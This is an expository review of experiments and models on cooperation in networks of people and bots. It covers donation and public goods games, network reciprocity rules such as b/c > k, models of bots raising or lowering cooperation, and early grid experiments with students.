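# Cooperation in networks of humans and machines: evidence from experiments on reciprocity

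## What do these experiments measure?

Cooperating means giving something up so that somebody else benefits. Biologists, economists and sociologists have long asked why people do it, since someone who takes the benefit and gives nothing up does better. Part of the answer is reciprocity, which means that people help those who help them. Another part may be who meets whom. Most people deal repeatedly with a few neighbours, friends or colleagues, who have neighbours of their own, and these ties form a network. Researchers have asked for decades whether reciprocity between neighbours can sustain cooperation across an entire network, first using mathematical models and later using experiments that pay volunteers to play simple games with their neighbours in the network. In some of these experiments, a computer program, usually called a bot, takes one or more of the positions. A network with both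 people and bots is called a mixed network.

### The games and their payoffs

All the games are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not contributing, though all would gain if everyone contributed. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

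Many network experiments use a special case, the donation game. A cooperator pays c so that a neighbour gets b, where b is larger than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, analysed a game with c at 50 points and b at 100, which gives one player in a pair these payoffs:

| Own choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
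|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 (R = b − c) | −50 (S = −c) |
| Defect | 100 (T = b) | 0 (P) |

Suppose a player, Ana, has four neighbours, three of whom cooperate this round. If Ana cooperates, she loses 50 points for each of the four, 200 in all, and receives 100 from each of the three cooperators, for a net gain of 100. If she defects, she keeps all 300. Defecting earns her 200 points more, whatever her neighbours choose. But if all five players reason that way, Ana gets 0, whereas she would have gained 200 if they had all cooperated.

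Ana makes a single choice that applies to all four neighbours, as is usual in network experiments. The price of cooperating therefore grows with a player's degree (the number of neighbours, written k). With eight neighbours, Ana would pay 400 points. She also cannot defect against the one defector without defecting against the three cooperators. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used the same rule with real money. Cooperators paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, and people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate. This is only weak evidence that the price itself deters people, because at a given number of cooperating neighbours, people with more neighbours also face more defectors.

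Some experiments use games other than the donation game. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) gave players 7 units for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for either choice against a defector. Theorists call this a weak Prisoner's Dilemma because S and P are equal. In her position, Ana would earn 21 units by cooperating and 30 by defecting. If she had four defecting neighbours, she would lose nothing by cooperating, whereas in the donation game she would lose 200 points.

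In a public goods game players choose an amount instead of a yes or no. The standard form, as Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, ran it, gives each of four people 20 points to keep or to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a contributed point brings every member 0.4 points, including the person who gave it. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, moved this game onto a network by giving each player a separate pool made up of that player and the k neighbours. With an endowment e, a contribution x and a multiplier a, player i earns

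$$\pi_i = e - x_i + \frac{a}{k+1}\sum_{j} x_j ,$$

where the sum runs over player i and all of i's neighbours. Give Ana 10 points and let the multiplier be 2. If she and three neighbours contribute everything and the fourth nothing, she earns 0.4 × 40 = 16. Had she kept her points, she would have earned 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. The dilemma is the same, but degree works differently: Ana can never spend more than her 10 points, however many neighbours she has, and a larger neighbourhood just spreads her contribution more thinly.

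### Who is next to whom

The simplest network is a lattice, a grid on which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues placed 625 people on a 25 by 25 grid and joined its opposite edges so that everyone had four neighbours. In a random network, chance determines which pairs are linked. Shirado and Christakis linked about 30% of all possible pairs among 16 people, which gave each person between four and five human neighbours on average. In a hub-dominated network, most people have few neighbours and a few people have very many. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues built one for 604 people, who had between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In the donation game above, the best-connected person in that network would give up 800 points to cooperate and the least connected would give up 100.

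Two networks can match in degree and still differ in clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Suri and Watts gave every player five neighbours but varied clustering from 1.00, in closed groups of six, to 0.09, in a random arrangement. In every network, players saw their five neighbours and what each had contributed. The networks differed only in the ties among those neighbours, which players could not see.

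Ties in a fixed network stay the same throughout the game, while members of a changeable network can make or break them, which researchers call rewiring. The experiment that Jordan and colleagues analysed included both kinds. In its slower changeable condition, the software picked 10% of all pairs after each round, told one member of each pair what the other had just done, and let that member cut an existing tie or create a missing one. In the faster condition, it picked 30%. Rewiring restores some of the selectivity that the single choice removes. A cooperator who drops a defector saves 50 points a round and still helps their other neighbours, while the defector loses 100.

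Many studies add a control in which the experimenters reshuffle everyone's neighbours each round. Players keep the same number of neighbours but rarely meet the same ones twice, so if cooperation differs between this control and the fixed network, the lasting ties are the likely cause.

### Forms of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, as when Ben covers Ana's shift because she covered his last month. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A player who makes one choice that applies to four neighbours has no single partner to copy, so experimenters look for conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more when more of one's neighbours have just cooperated. For example, Ana is a conditional cooperator if she contributes after a round in which three neighbours did and stops after a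 round in which only one did.

Reputation-based reciprocity can occur between people who have never met. Ben helps Carla because he has heard that she helps others, or so that others will hear that he helped her. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest model of this, in which each person has an "image score" that counts their past acts of help, and others consult the score before deciding whether to help. In generalized reciprocity, or paying it forward, a stranger lets Ana into the queue and she later does the same for someone else. *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity* distinguishes this from direct reciprocity.

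Network reciprocity is the advantage cooperators gain when the network lets them interact mostly with one another. Despite its name, it doesn't require anyone to return a favour. For example, if everyone on a street always helps their next-door neighbours and nobody else, they do well even if they never look at what those neighbours have done. Network reciprocity and conditional cooperation can occur together or separately, which is one reason it is hard to infer a mechanism from a cooperation rate.

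### Local and global cooperation

The main measure is usually global cooperation, the share of the group that cooperates in a round. It can differ from local cooperation, which is cooperation between neighbours.

Local cooperation, measured here by the number of ties between cooperators, can rise while global cooperation, the share of people who cooperate, falls. In a ring of twelve people, each person has two neighbours. If six cooperators alternate with six defectors, no two cooperators are neighbours. In the 50-and-100-point donation game, each cooperator then loses 100 points a round and each defector gains 200. If the six cooperators instead sit side by side, the global rate is still 50% and the group still earns 600 points, but there are now five ties between cooperators, who earn about 67 points on average while defectors earn about 33. If one cooperator at the end of the block then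 defects, the global rate falls to 42%, but four ties between cooperators remain, compared with none in the alternating ring.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) measure local clustering by assortment, which is the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the same share for a defector's neighbours. It is −1 on the alternating ring and about 0.67 when the six sit together. Local clustering and overall cooperation also differ in real groups. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move about on a grid with empty cells. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the cooperators on their edges stopped tolerating defecting neighbours, and mobility made no noticeable difference to the overall level of cooperation.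 Takács and colleagues say that large-scale cooperation often grows out of local success, which may be true, but an experiment has to measure both to show it.

### A typical session

Most of the online experiments recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short tasks for pay. Researchers usually screen these workers first. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* admitted only workers with 1,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate, and let nobody join twice. The workers also had to pass a connection check, a check that they were human and a test on the rules. Those who pass the screening wait until the group is full. Suri and Watts needed 24 people at the same time, and got them by announcing the time of each game the evening before to a standing panel of 152 people.

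In a session run by Shirado and Christakis, 16 people each start with a dollar and play 30 rounds in about 24 minutes. Each round they choose, learn what their neighbours chose, and sometimes get the chance to change a tie. They know their neighbours by made-up names that stay the same. They do not know when the game will end, because people who know the last round is near have little reason to keep up a good relationship. Other studies use the same basic design with different numbers. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* reports games of 15 rounds that paid $3 for taking part plus a dollar for every 2,000 points.

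The experiments differ in what they show players. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed each player the neighbours' choices and payoffs. Jordan and colleagues showed only the choices, so players could copy a cooperative neighbour but could not directly identify and copy the one who had earned the most. This difference matters for testing theory because many models assume that players copy their highest-earning neighbour.

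People also drop out of online experiments far more often than laboratory ones. When a player in Suri and Watts's games stopped responding, the software repeated that player's previous contribution for the rest of the game. A few positions in their "all-human" networks were therefore technically bots for a while, and Suri and Watts discarded games in which too many of the choices were automatic.

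The number of participants in these studies overstates how much independent evidence they provide. If one person defects early, their neighbours may defect in response, and then their neighbours' neighbours, so a session of 16 people counts as one independent observation. Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people, who formed 64 groups, eight for each condition. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments...*, had 400 players in 25 independent groups. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 players but only one lattice and one hub-dominated network, a weakness that Rand and colleagues point out.

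Adding up rounds does not help either. Suri and Watts noticed that a group that happens to start with high cooperation tends to stay above the others, even though cooperation usually declines over the rounds, so a chance difference at the start can be mistaken for an effect of the network. These chance differences are not small. In four of the conditions that Shirado and Christakis ran, average initial cooperation ranged from 60.4% to 69.9%. Careful studies compare group averages or use statistical methods that account for dependence within a session.

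### Where the machine comes in

A machine can enter such a network as a player, with its own position and neighbours, and cooperate or defect by its own rule. Machine players vary widely, and some follow very crude rules. Suri and Watts had a computer play four of the 24 positions and contribute either everything or nothing in every round. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, filled every position with a large language model (a program trained on text) that received a summary of the last round and returned a choice.

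A machine can also advise people on their ties. Some of Shirado and Christakis's bots offered a human neighbour the chance to make or break a tie with another person, which the human could decline. These bots were also players who held a position in the network and cooperated in every round. To separate the effects of these two roles, the experimenters ran other sessions in which bots cooperated but made no offers about ties.

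Finally, a machine can assist a human player, as when a car brakes or steers for the driver. The person is still the player in the network, but the software produces some of the behavior that others see.

A bot in any role may be covert (participants do not know about it) or disclosed (participants are told it is a bot). The computer-played positions in Suri and Watts's games were covert. Suri and Watts acknowledge that experimental economists reject such deception in principle, while psychologists accept it when the benefit of the research outweighs the harm.

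*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that contain both people and machines, sorts the possible effects by where they arise. Some come from the machine's own behaviour. If eight of 16 people cooperate and four bots that always cooperate join them, the rate across all members rises from 50% to 60% even though no person has done anything differently. The figure to look for is therefore the cooperation rate among the people alone. Other effects arise because people treat a machine differently from a person, for instance by cooperating less once they know it is a machine, a drop known as the machine penalty. The review also places machines' dealings with one another in this category. Finally, the presence of machines can change how people treat each other, including people who have no tie to a machine.

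Researchers can measure how knowing about a bot changes people's behavior by running the same bot with and without disclosing it, as Shirado and Christakis did for one of their advising strategies. To detect a change in how people treat each other, they need to compare groups that include bots with all-human groups, and preferably also look at people some distance from the nearest bot.

Tsvetkova and colleagues exclude recommender systems, bot-assisted people and mixed road traffic from their review, so applying their distinction to advisers and assistants extends it beyond the cases they covered. This seems harmless for advisers, because the machine's offer of a tie is separate from the person's answer. The distinction is harder to apply to an assistant, because the neighbours see a single action that the person and the software produced together.

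## When does theory say local structure favours cooperation, and what do bots change?

In most mathematical models of cooperation on networks, the players have no memory and make no plans. Each one is a cooperator or a defector and changes only by copying a neighbour. Theorists chose such simple players to find out whether the arrangement of ties could sustain cooperation by itself, without anyone returning a favour.

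### Clusters on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known early model in 1992. May describes it in *Necessity and Chance* as a deterministic game on a square grid, with a cooperator or a defector in every cell. Each player plays a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with the eight surrounding players and also with itself, which makes sense if a "player" is a group holding a territory. Two cooperators score 1 each, a defector scores T against a cooperator, and every other score is 0. Each cell then takes on the strategy of the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbours.

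In a field of defectors, each member of a block of four cooperators scores 4, three from the others and one from itself. The best-placed defectors outside touch two cooperators and score 2T, so the block grows if T is below 2. In a field of cooperators, a defector on the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5T, while a cooperator with no defector nearby scores 9. The defector block therefore grows at its corners if T is above 1.8.

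When T is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow. Nowak and May found that the clusters then expand, collide and break up without end, while the overall share of cooperators stays near 32% for almost any starting arrangement. Cooperators would die out if everyone met everyone else, but they survive on the grid because those inside a cluster mostly meet one another. This effect is called network reciprocity. May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexist over a broad range of T when cells sit at irregular distances, update at different times or win partly by chance.

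### The rule b/c > k

The grid model gives thresholds for only one layout and one way of copying. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues looked for a condition that would apply to many networks in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006). Their players are also unconditional cooperators and defectors, but they play the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to receive a benefit b.

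Strategies spread by death-birth updating. At each step one randomly chosen player dies, and the neighbours compete for the empty position with chances proportional to their fitness. In social terms, a person drops their strategy and copies a neighbour's, and neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. A player's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w measures how strongly the game affects fitness. Under weak selection w is close to 0, so the game is only one of many influences on who gets copied.

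To define success, Ohtsuki and colleagues start with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors. Sooner or later the population becomes all cooperators or all defectors, and the chance that the lone cooperator's strategy takes over is its fixation probability. If payoffs had no influence, that chance would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when the chance is higher than 1/N. For weak selection, and a population much larger than the number of neighbours k, this happens when

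$$\frac{b}{c} > k .$$

The reason is easiest to see at a single vacancy. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are both next to the empty position. Write $q_{C|C}$ for the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and $q_{C|D}$ for the chance that a defector's neighbour does. Leaving out whatever both receive from the vacant position, their payoffs are

$$P_C = b(k-1)\,q_{C|C} - ck, \qquad P_D = b(k-1)\,q_{C|D}.$$

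The outcome now depends on how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has, and counting ties between cooperators gives the answer. When cooperation spreads into a defector's position, the new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour for certain, the one who supplied the strategy. The other k − 1 neighbours cooperate at the rate usual around a defector. The network therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)$q_{C|D}$ ties between cooperators, on average. When a defector's strategy replaces a cooperator, one neighbour must be a defector, and the network loses (k − 1)$q_{C|C}$ such ties. Under weak selection these two events happen about equally often, so local clustering settles where the gain equals the loss:

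$$(k-1)\,(q_{C|C} - q_{C|D}) = 1 .$$

The cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That neighbour is worth b, and cooperating costs ck, so $P_C - P_D = b - ck$, which is positive when b/c > k.

In the game with costs of 50 and benefits of 100, b/c is 2. Ana has four neighbours, so selection would favour defection unless each of her favours gave the recipient more than 200 points. The groups Shirado and Christakis studied had the same b/c and slightly more neighbours, so they were also below the threshold.

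"Favours" can mean only a slight advantage here. The formulas in the supplement of Ohtsuki and colleagues imply that the fixation probability of a lone cooperator divided by that of a lone defector is about 1 + w(N − 1)(b − ck). For 101 players with four neighbours each, c = 1, b = 5 and w = 0.001, the ratio is 1.1. A lone cooperator is then 10% more likely to take over than a lone defector would be, though either one nearly always fails. The rule gives the direction of selection but not the share of people who will cooperate in an experiment.

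Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in simulations on rings, grids, random networks and hub-dominated networks of 100 and 500 players, with a million runs for each setting. They concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient. The rule fit worst when players averaged ten neighbours and some had many more than others, and it fit better in the larger populations.

The rule also depends on how players change strategy. Under what Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, a player may also keep their own strategy, and is more likely to do so when their payoff is higher. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators they face, so they change less readily, and the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating, a successful player reproduces first and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation, however large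 b is. The competing cooperator and defector are now neighbours, so the defector benefits from the cooperator. This cancels the cooperator's advantage of having one more cooperating neighbour and leaves only the cost. The three procedures lead to almost the same result in a population without a network, but not on a network, so applying the rule to people on a network also means assuming something about how they learn.

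### Hubs and strong ties

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived their rule for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated networks dominated by hubs and found much more cooperation. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* attributes the increase to ties between hubs. When a cooperating hub is tied to a defecting hub, and each has many poorly connected neighbours, the defecting hub earns a great deal at first. Its neighbours therefore copy it, which soon leaves it few cooperators to exploit. The cooperating hub's neighbours copy their hub too, and then they help it. The cooperating hub comes to earn more than the defecting hub, which eventually switches to cooperation.

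These simulations used strong selection, as *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* points out, so they do not simply extend the b/c rule. Their results also depend on how much hubs pay to cooperate. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compared two cost schemes on networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. Cooperators could prevail in hub-dominated networks even when they paid separately for every neighbour, but they did far better when they paid one fixed total, however many neighbours they had. In most donation games with people, hubs pay for every neighbour.

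Later simulations found limits to the hub advantage. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that large differences in players' numbers of connections can hinder cooperation, and that under some conditions tight local clusters of cooperators sustain it better than hubs do. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) reports that whether hubs cooperate at all depends on the layout of the network. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026), cooperators took over a hub-dominated network completely when the multiplier on contributions was at least 4. That advantage weakened when players also tended to conform to their neighbours, and the starting point then influenced which behaviour won.

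For weak selection, there is now an exact answer for any network. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, obtained it by following strategies backwards. Every player took their strategy from a neighbour, who took it from another neighbour, so a strategy's ancestry is a random walk through the network. Two players are likely to have the same strategy if their walks soon meet. Let $t_n$ be the expected time until two such walks meet when they start n random steps apart. Selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

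$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^{*} = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1},$$

provided that $t_3$ is larger than $t_1$. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 appear because death-birth updating makes players two steps apart compete for the position between them. A cooperator pays more in costs than those rivals do, but gains if its own neighbours, one step away, are likelier to cooperate than the rivals' neighbours, who can be three steps away.

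In a star, where one hub has all the ties, an odd number of steps always leads from the hub to an outer player or from an outer player to the hub. So $t_3$ equals $t_1$, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If two large stars are joined by a tie between their hubs, cooperation needs only b/c > 2.5. The contrast with Santos and Pacheco's hubs arises partly because Allen and colleagues' main model gives each player the average payoff per tie, whereas a hub in the earlier simulations benefited from adding up many payoffs.

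Cooperation does best where people have strong ties in pairs. If everyone has five equal ties, the threshold for b/c is 5. If one of the five becomes four times as strong as the others, so that the pair interact and copy each other more, the threshold falls to 3.2. At ten times the strength, it is below 1.9. This matters because people in real social networks may know hundreds of others but deal closely with only a few. Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks with equally strong ties. In 71% of them, cooperation was possible if the benefit was large enough, and the b/c required was always above the average degree. Networks with identical lists of degrees could have different thresholds.

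### A rival account based on reciprocity

Copying a neighbour with a higher payoff can lower a player's own payoff, because the player adopts the neighbour's strategy but keeps its own neighbours. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) illustrates this with a square block of four cooperators on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. Suppose a cooperator gives up c = 1 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b = 5. Each cooperator in the block receives 10 from its two cooperating neighbours and gives up 4, for a payoff of 6. A defector on the edge of the block has one cooperating neighbour and receives 5. If it copies the cooperator, it still receives 5 but now gives up 4, so its payoff drops to 1.

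Experiments also suggest that people respond more to what their neighbours did than to what those neighbours earned, so Dercole and colleagues built a model on direct reciprocity. Its cooperators help neighbours who cooperate. When a neighbour exploits them, they stop playing with that neighbour for a while and then try again. Its defectors always defect. From time to time, a player estimates what each strategy would earn over the coming rounds and picks the better one. Players who look only one round ahead defect on every network, but cooperation can earn more when they look further ahead, because a defector loses partners.

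For a player who looks infinitely far ahead, the condition is

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{k}{k_C}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $k_C$ is the number of cooperators among the k neighbours, and P is the long-run chance that a permanent defector will exploit a permanent cooperator in any one interaction. If players reconsider about once in a hundred rounds, P is roughly 0.1. With four neighbours, only one of whom cooperates, b/c then has to exceed about 1.4. With a short horizon the required benefit is higher. Above a threshold that depends on the network, cooperation spreads to everyone from any two neighbouring cooperators. Hubs help only if they start out as cooperators.

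In both accounts, cooperation is easier when people have few neighbours, so an experiment that finds more cooperation at low degree does not show which is right. Players attend to other people's earnings in the imitation models and to their own future dealings with a neighbour in the reciprocity model. The reciprocity model also differs from the experiments, because its cooperators can stop playing with one defector while still helping everybody else, whereas Ana must make a single choice for all four neighbours.

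### Bots as a third kind of player

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) adds bots to the death-birth model. Each position in the network has k neighbours and holds a permanent bot with probability p. Ordinary players, who represent people, fill the remaining positions and cooperate or defect with one another as before. A cooperator receives a payoff $\alpha_C$ from each neighbouring bot, and a defector receives $\alpha_D$. Ordinary players change strategy by copying other ordinary players, never bots, so bots can influence behaviour only by changing the payoffs of the ordinary players around them.

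Fu and colleagues concentrate on two types of bot. Tit-for-tat-like bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so in the donation game a cooperator earns $\alpha_C = b - c$ from one and a defector earns $\alpha_D = 0$. Unlike real tit-for-tat, these bots respond at once and need no memory. Neutral bots give everyone 0, and a cooperator loses nothing by being tied to one, so for its neighbours a neutral bot is equivalent to an empty site in the network.

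To measure the result, the model lets ordinary players switch strategy at random on very rare occasions. Between these switches the population has time to become all cooperators or all defectors, and it moves back and forth between the two over the long run. The long-run cooperation level is

$$\lambda_C = \frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C + \rho_D},$$

where $\rho_C$ and $\rho_D$ are the fixation probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector among the ordinary players. A level of 70% means that people are all cooperating about 70% of the time, which is different from 70% of them cooperating in every round. If payoffs had no influence, the level would be 50%, so Fu and colleagues ask how many bots it takes to raise it above 50% when b/c is below k.

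The same accounting as before gives the answer. A cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, worth b. With tit-for-tat-like bots it also has, on average, (k − 1)p bots among its other neighbours, and each gives it b while giving a defector nothing. The total cost is still ck. Cooperation therefore needs b(1 + (k − 1)p) > ck, or

$$p > \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{k-1}.$$

Neutral bots add no benefit, but they reduce the cost, because the cooperator pays only for its human neighbours. Counting the contested position, there are 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p) of those on average, so the old rule holds with this smaller number in place of k. Solving for p gives

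$$p > \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{(c/b)(k-1)}.$$

With four neighbours and b/c = 3, the minimum for tit-for-tat-like bots is (4/3 − 1)/3, about 11%. For neutral bots it is (4/3 − 1)/(1/3 × 3), about 33%. The minimum changes quickly with the benefit, as these values for k = 4 show:

| b/c | Minimum share, tit-for-tat-like bots | Minimum share, neutral bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 11% | 33% |
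| 3.5 | 5% | 17% |

The general formula also covers bots that always cooperate, although Fu and colleagues do not single them out in their main analysis. Such a bot gives b to cooperators and defectors alike, and a cooperator still loses c by helping it. With these payoffs, the bots' effect on the threshold cancels out, and the condition is again b/c > k, whatever their share. The same is true of bots that always defect. In this model, a bot can make cooperation viable only if it treats cooperators better than defectors, or at least spares cooperators the cost of helping it.

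### Why more bots can mean less cooperation

Past the minimum, extra bots raise cooperation for a while and then lower it. For tit-for-tat-like bots in the donation game, the approximation by Fu and colleagues reduces to

$$\lambda_C \approx \frac12 + \frac{wN}{4(k-1)}\; A(p)\,\bigl[1+(k-1)(1-p)\bigr]\,\bigl[b(1+(k-1)p)-ck\bigr],$$

where N counts bots as well as people. The last bracket is the cooperator's payoff advantage, which grows as bots become more common. The bracket before it is the number of human neighbours, which shrinks. A(p) is the average of 1 − 1/m for people with m human neighbours, where m is at least 1, and it reflects how much choice people have about whom to copy. Someone with four human neighbours can copy whichever does well, but someone with only one has nobody to compare that neighbour with. When nearly every position holds a bot, payoffs have almost no influence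 on who copies whom, and the level falls back to 50%. Bots also separate cooperators from each other and cut off the routes by which cooperation could reach defectors.

Fu and colleagues simulated networks of 800 positions with four neighbours each and b/c = 3.5. Cooperation peaked when bots held between 40% and 50% of the positions, and the peak came at a smaller share for tit-for-tat-like bots than for neutral ones. The simulations agreed well with the formula until bots outnumbered people. At these settings, the formula gives cooperation of about 42% without bots, 56% at the best share of neutral bots, and 78% at the best share of tit-for-tat-like bots. Neutral bots therefore help rather little even at their best share, which requires almost as many bots as people. The peak also appeared with other values of b/c and in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which a player facing a defector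 does better by cooperating.

In an extension, Fu and colleagues let language models run the bots on small networks where players had different numbers of neighbours. Some of these bots were slow to punish and quick to reciprocate, some punished for a limited time, and some always cooperated. The researchers placed the bots at random or on hubs, and again found a minimum share and a best share of bots, which depended on how strictly the bots policed their neighbours. The extension tests whether the pattern holds with more elaborate bots, but not how people would react to them, because the ordinary players were still simulated.

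### Cooperation can rise while earnings fall

More cooperation need not make people better off. Neutral bots take the place of human neighbours who could have exchanged help, and ties to these bots pay nothing. With the figures above and b − c = 1, people on the network without bots would earn about 1.7 per round on average, because everyone cooperates 42% of the time and each person's four ties then pay 1 each. At the share of neutral bots that is best for cooperation, people would cooperate 56% of the time, but each would have only about two human neighbours and would earn about 1.1.

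He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs*, found this tradeoff in simulations with bots that do not play the game. The bots add a fixed amount to every neighbour's payoff, or subtract it, without knowing who cooperated, much as a platform might promote or demote every post in one section of its site. The players occupy a grid of 10,000 positions, each with eight neighbours, and copy neighbours with higher payoffs with high probability.

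Bots that subtracted payoffs promoted cooperation more effectively than bots that added them. Without bots, 58% of players cooperated at b/c = 21. Bots in 10% of the positions were enough to keep cooperation high if each subtracted the payoff from one act of mutual cooperation, whereas bots that gave a large bonus reduced cooperation. He et al. attribute this to the bots' neighbours, who are mainly defectors for some time because most isolated cooperators disappear early. Penalties therefore fall mostly on defectors, and bonuses mostly help them. The bots had no effect in a population where everyone met everyone else.

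In the simulations, average payoffs fell as bots took up more of the grid, even where cooperation remained high. For example, a player with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8 if each tie pays 1. If two of those neighbours are replaced with bots that each subtract 1, the player earns 4, although everyone still cooperates. When b/c was only about 8, cooperation collapsed without bots, and a moderate share of bots with a mild penalty could restore it. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many bots it takes, and can't be judged from the cooperation rate alone.

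Bots that play the game and cooperate nearly all the time can reduce cooperation among ordinary players. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, let ordinary players copy bots as well as each other, again on a grid with eight neighbours. When payoffs had little influence on copying, the bots raised cooperation because there was more cooperation around to copy. When players copied mostly on the basis of payoffs, the bots lowered cooperation. Defectors next to a cooperative bot earned well and others copied them, which broke up clusters of cooperators that would have survived without the bots. Where the grid could not sustain cooperation by itself, fewer than 10% of the ordinary players cooperated even when bots held half the positions.

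The same bots can help or harm cooperation depending on how simulated players compare their earnings. Si and colleagues also tried a version in which a strategy is a probability of cooperating, and each player draws an actual choice from it. A bot with a 90% chance of cooperating occasionally defects, and sometimes earns more than the defectors around it. Its neighbours then copy its 90% chance of cooperating, so cooperation spreads. When players instead earned the average payoff for their probabilities, the bots never had these high-earning rounds, and they harmed cooperation again.

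### What the models take for granted

All these results, except the reciprocity model of Dercole and colleagues, depend on players copying neighbours partly because those neighbours earn more. Experiments have found little sign that people do this, so the b/c rule could fail in a laboratory even if its mathematics is right, or hold there for the reason Dercole and colleagues give. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may update their strategies differently, and say that others could adapt the model to account for this.

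The theory is also hard to compare with experiments because it assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect which strategies spread, while participants in a paid experiment have every reason to care about the points. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the exact threshold for arbitrary networks stays accurate when cooperating lowers a player's fitness by 2.5%. This supports using the threshold when stakes are small, but the reversal that Si and colleagues found came from players who followed payoffs closely.

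In the base model of Fu and colleagues, bots are also placed at random on a network where everybody has the same number of neighbours, and nobody copies a bot. They relaxed each of these conditions in further simulations, but the formulas for the minimum share depend on them. In an experiment with covert bots, people can't tell which neighbours are bots, so they may copy them. They also can't choose to cooperate only with humans. Ana, for example, makes one choice for all her neighbours and gives up 50 points for each of them if she cooperates, so no bot in her game could be neutral in the model's sense. Tit-for-tat-like bots are easier to build, but when experimenters placed tit-for-tat bots among people, cooperation did not rise.

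## Does a fixed network make people cooperate?

Models in which players copy successful neighbours predict that fixed ties can sustain cooperation where random mixing would destroy it. The early experiments with people showed no lasting benefit from fixed ties. Later researchers found one, but only when cooperating paid well and people had few neighbours.

### Large networks where cooperation fell

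In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) set out to repeat Nowak and May's simulation with people. They gave 169 engineering students in Madrid positions on a 13 by 13 grid with joined edges, so everyone had eight neighbours. A student earned 7 cents from each neighbour for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a neighbour who defected. After every round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours, and 58 in new fixed positions.

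More than half of the students cooperated at the start, but the rate levelled off at a low value after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% while the neighbours kept changing. When fixed positions returned, cooperation restarted at 32% and fell faster than the first time, to about the same low level. When Grujić and colleagues simulated Nowak and May's copying rule on a grid of this size with the same payoffs, cooperation instead either died out or took over almost completely, depending on the starting arrangement.

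Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used the same payoffs for 625 people on a grid and 604 on a hub-dominated network. The participants, students aged 17 and 18 from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with reshuffled ones. Cooperation in both networks fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then drifted down to around 30%, along nearly identical curves. Based on Santos and Pacheco's simulations, it should have been much higher in the network with hubs. Students with many neighbours cooperated about as often as the rest, although the network had too few hubs for a precise estimate.

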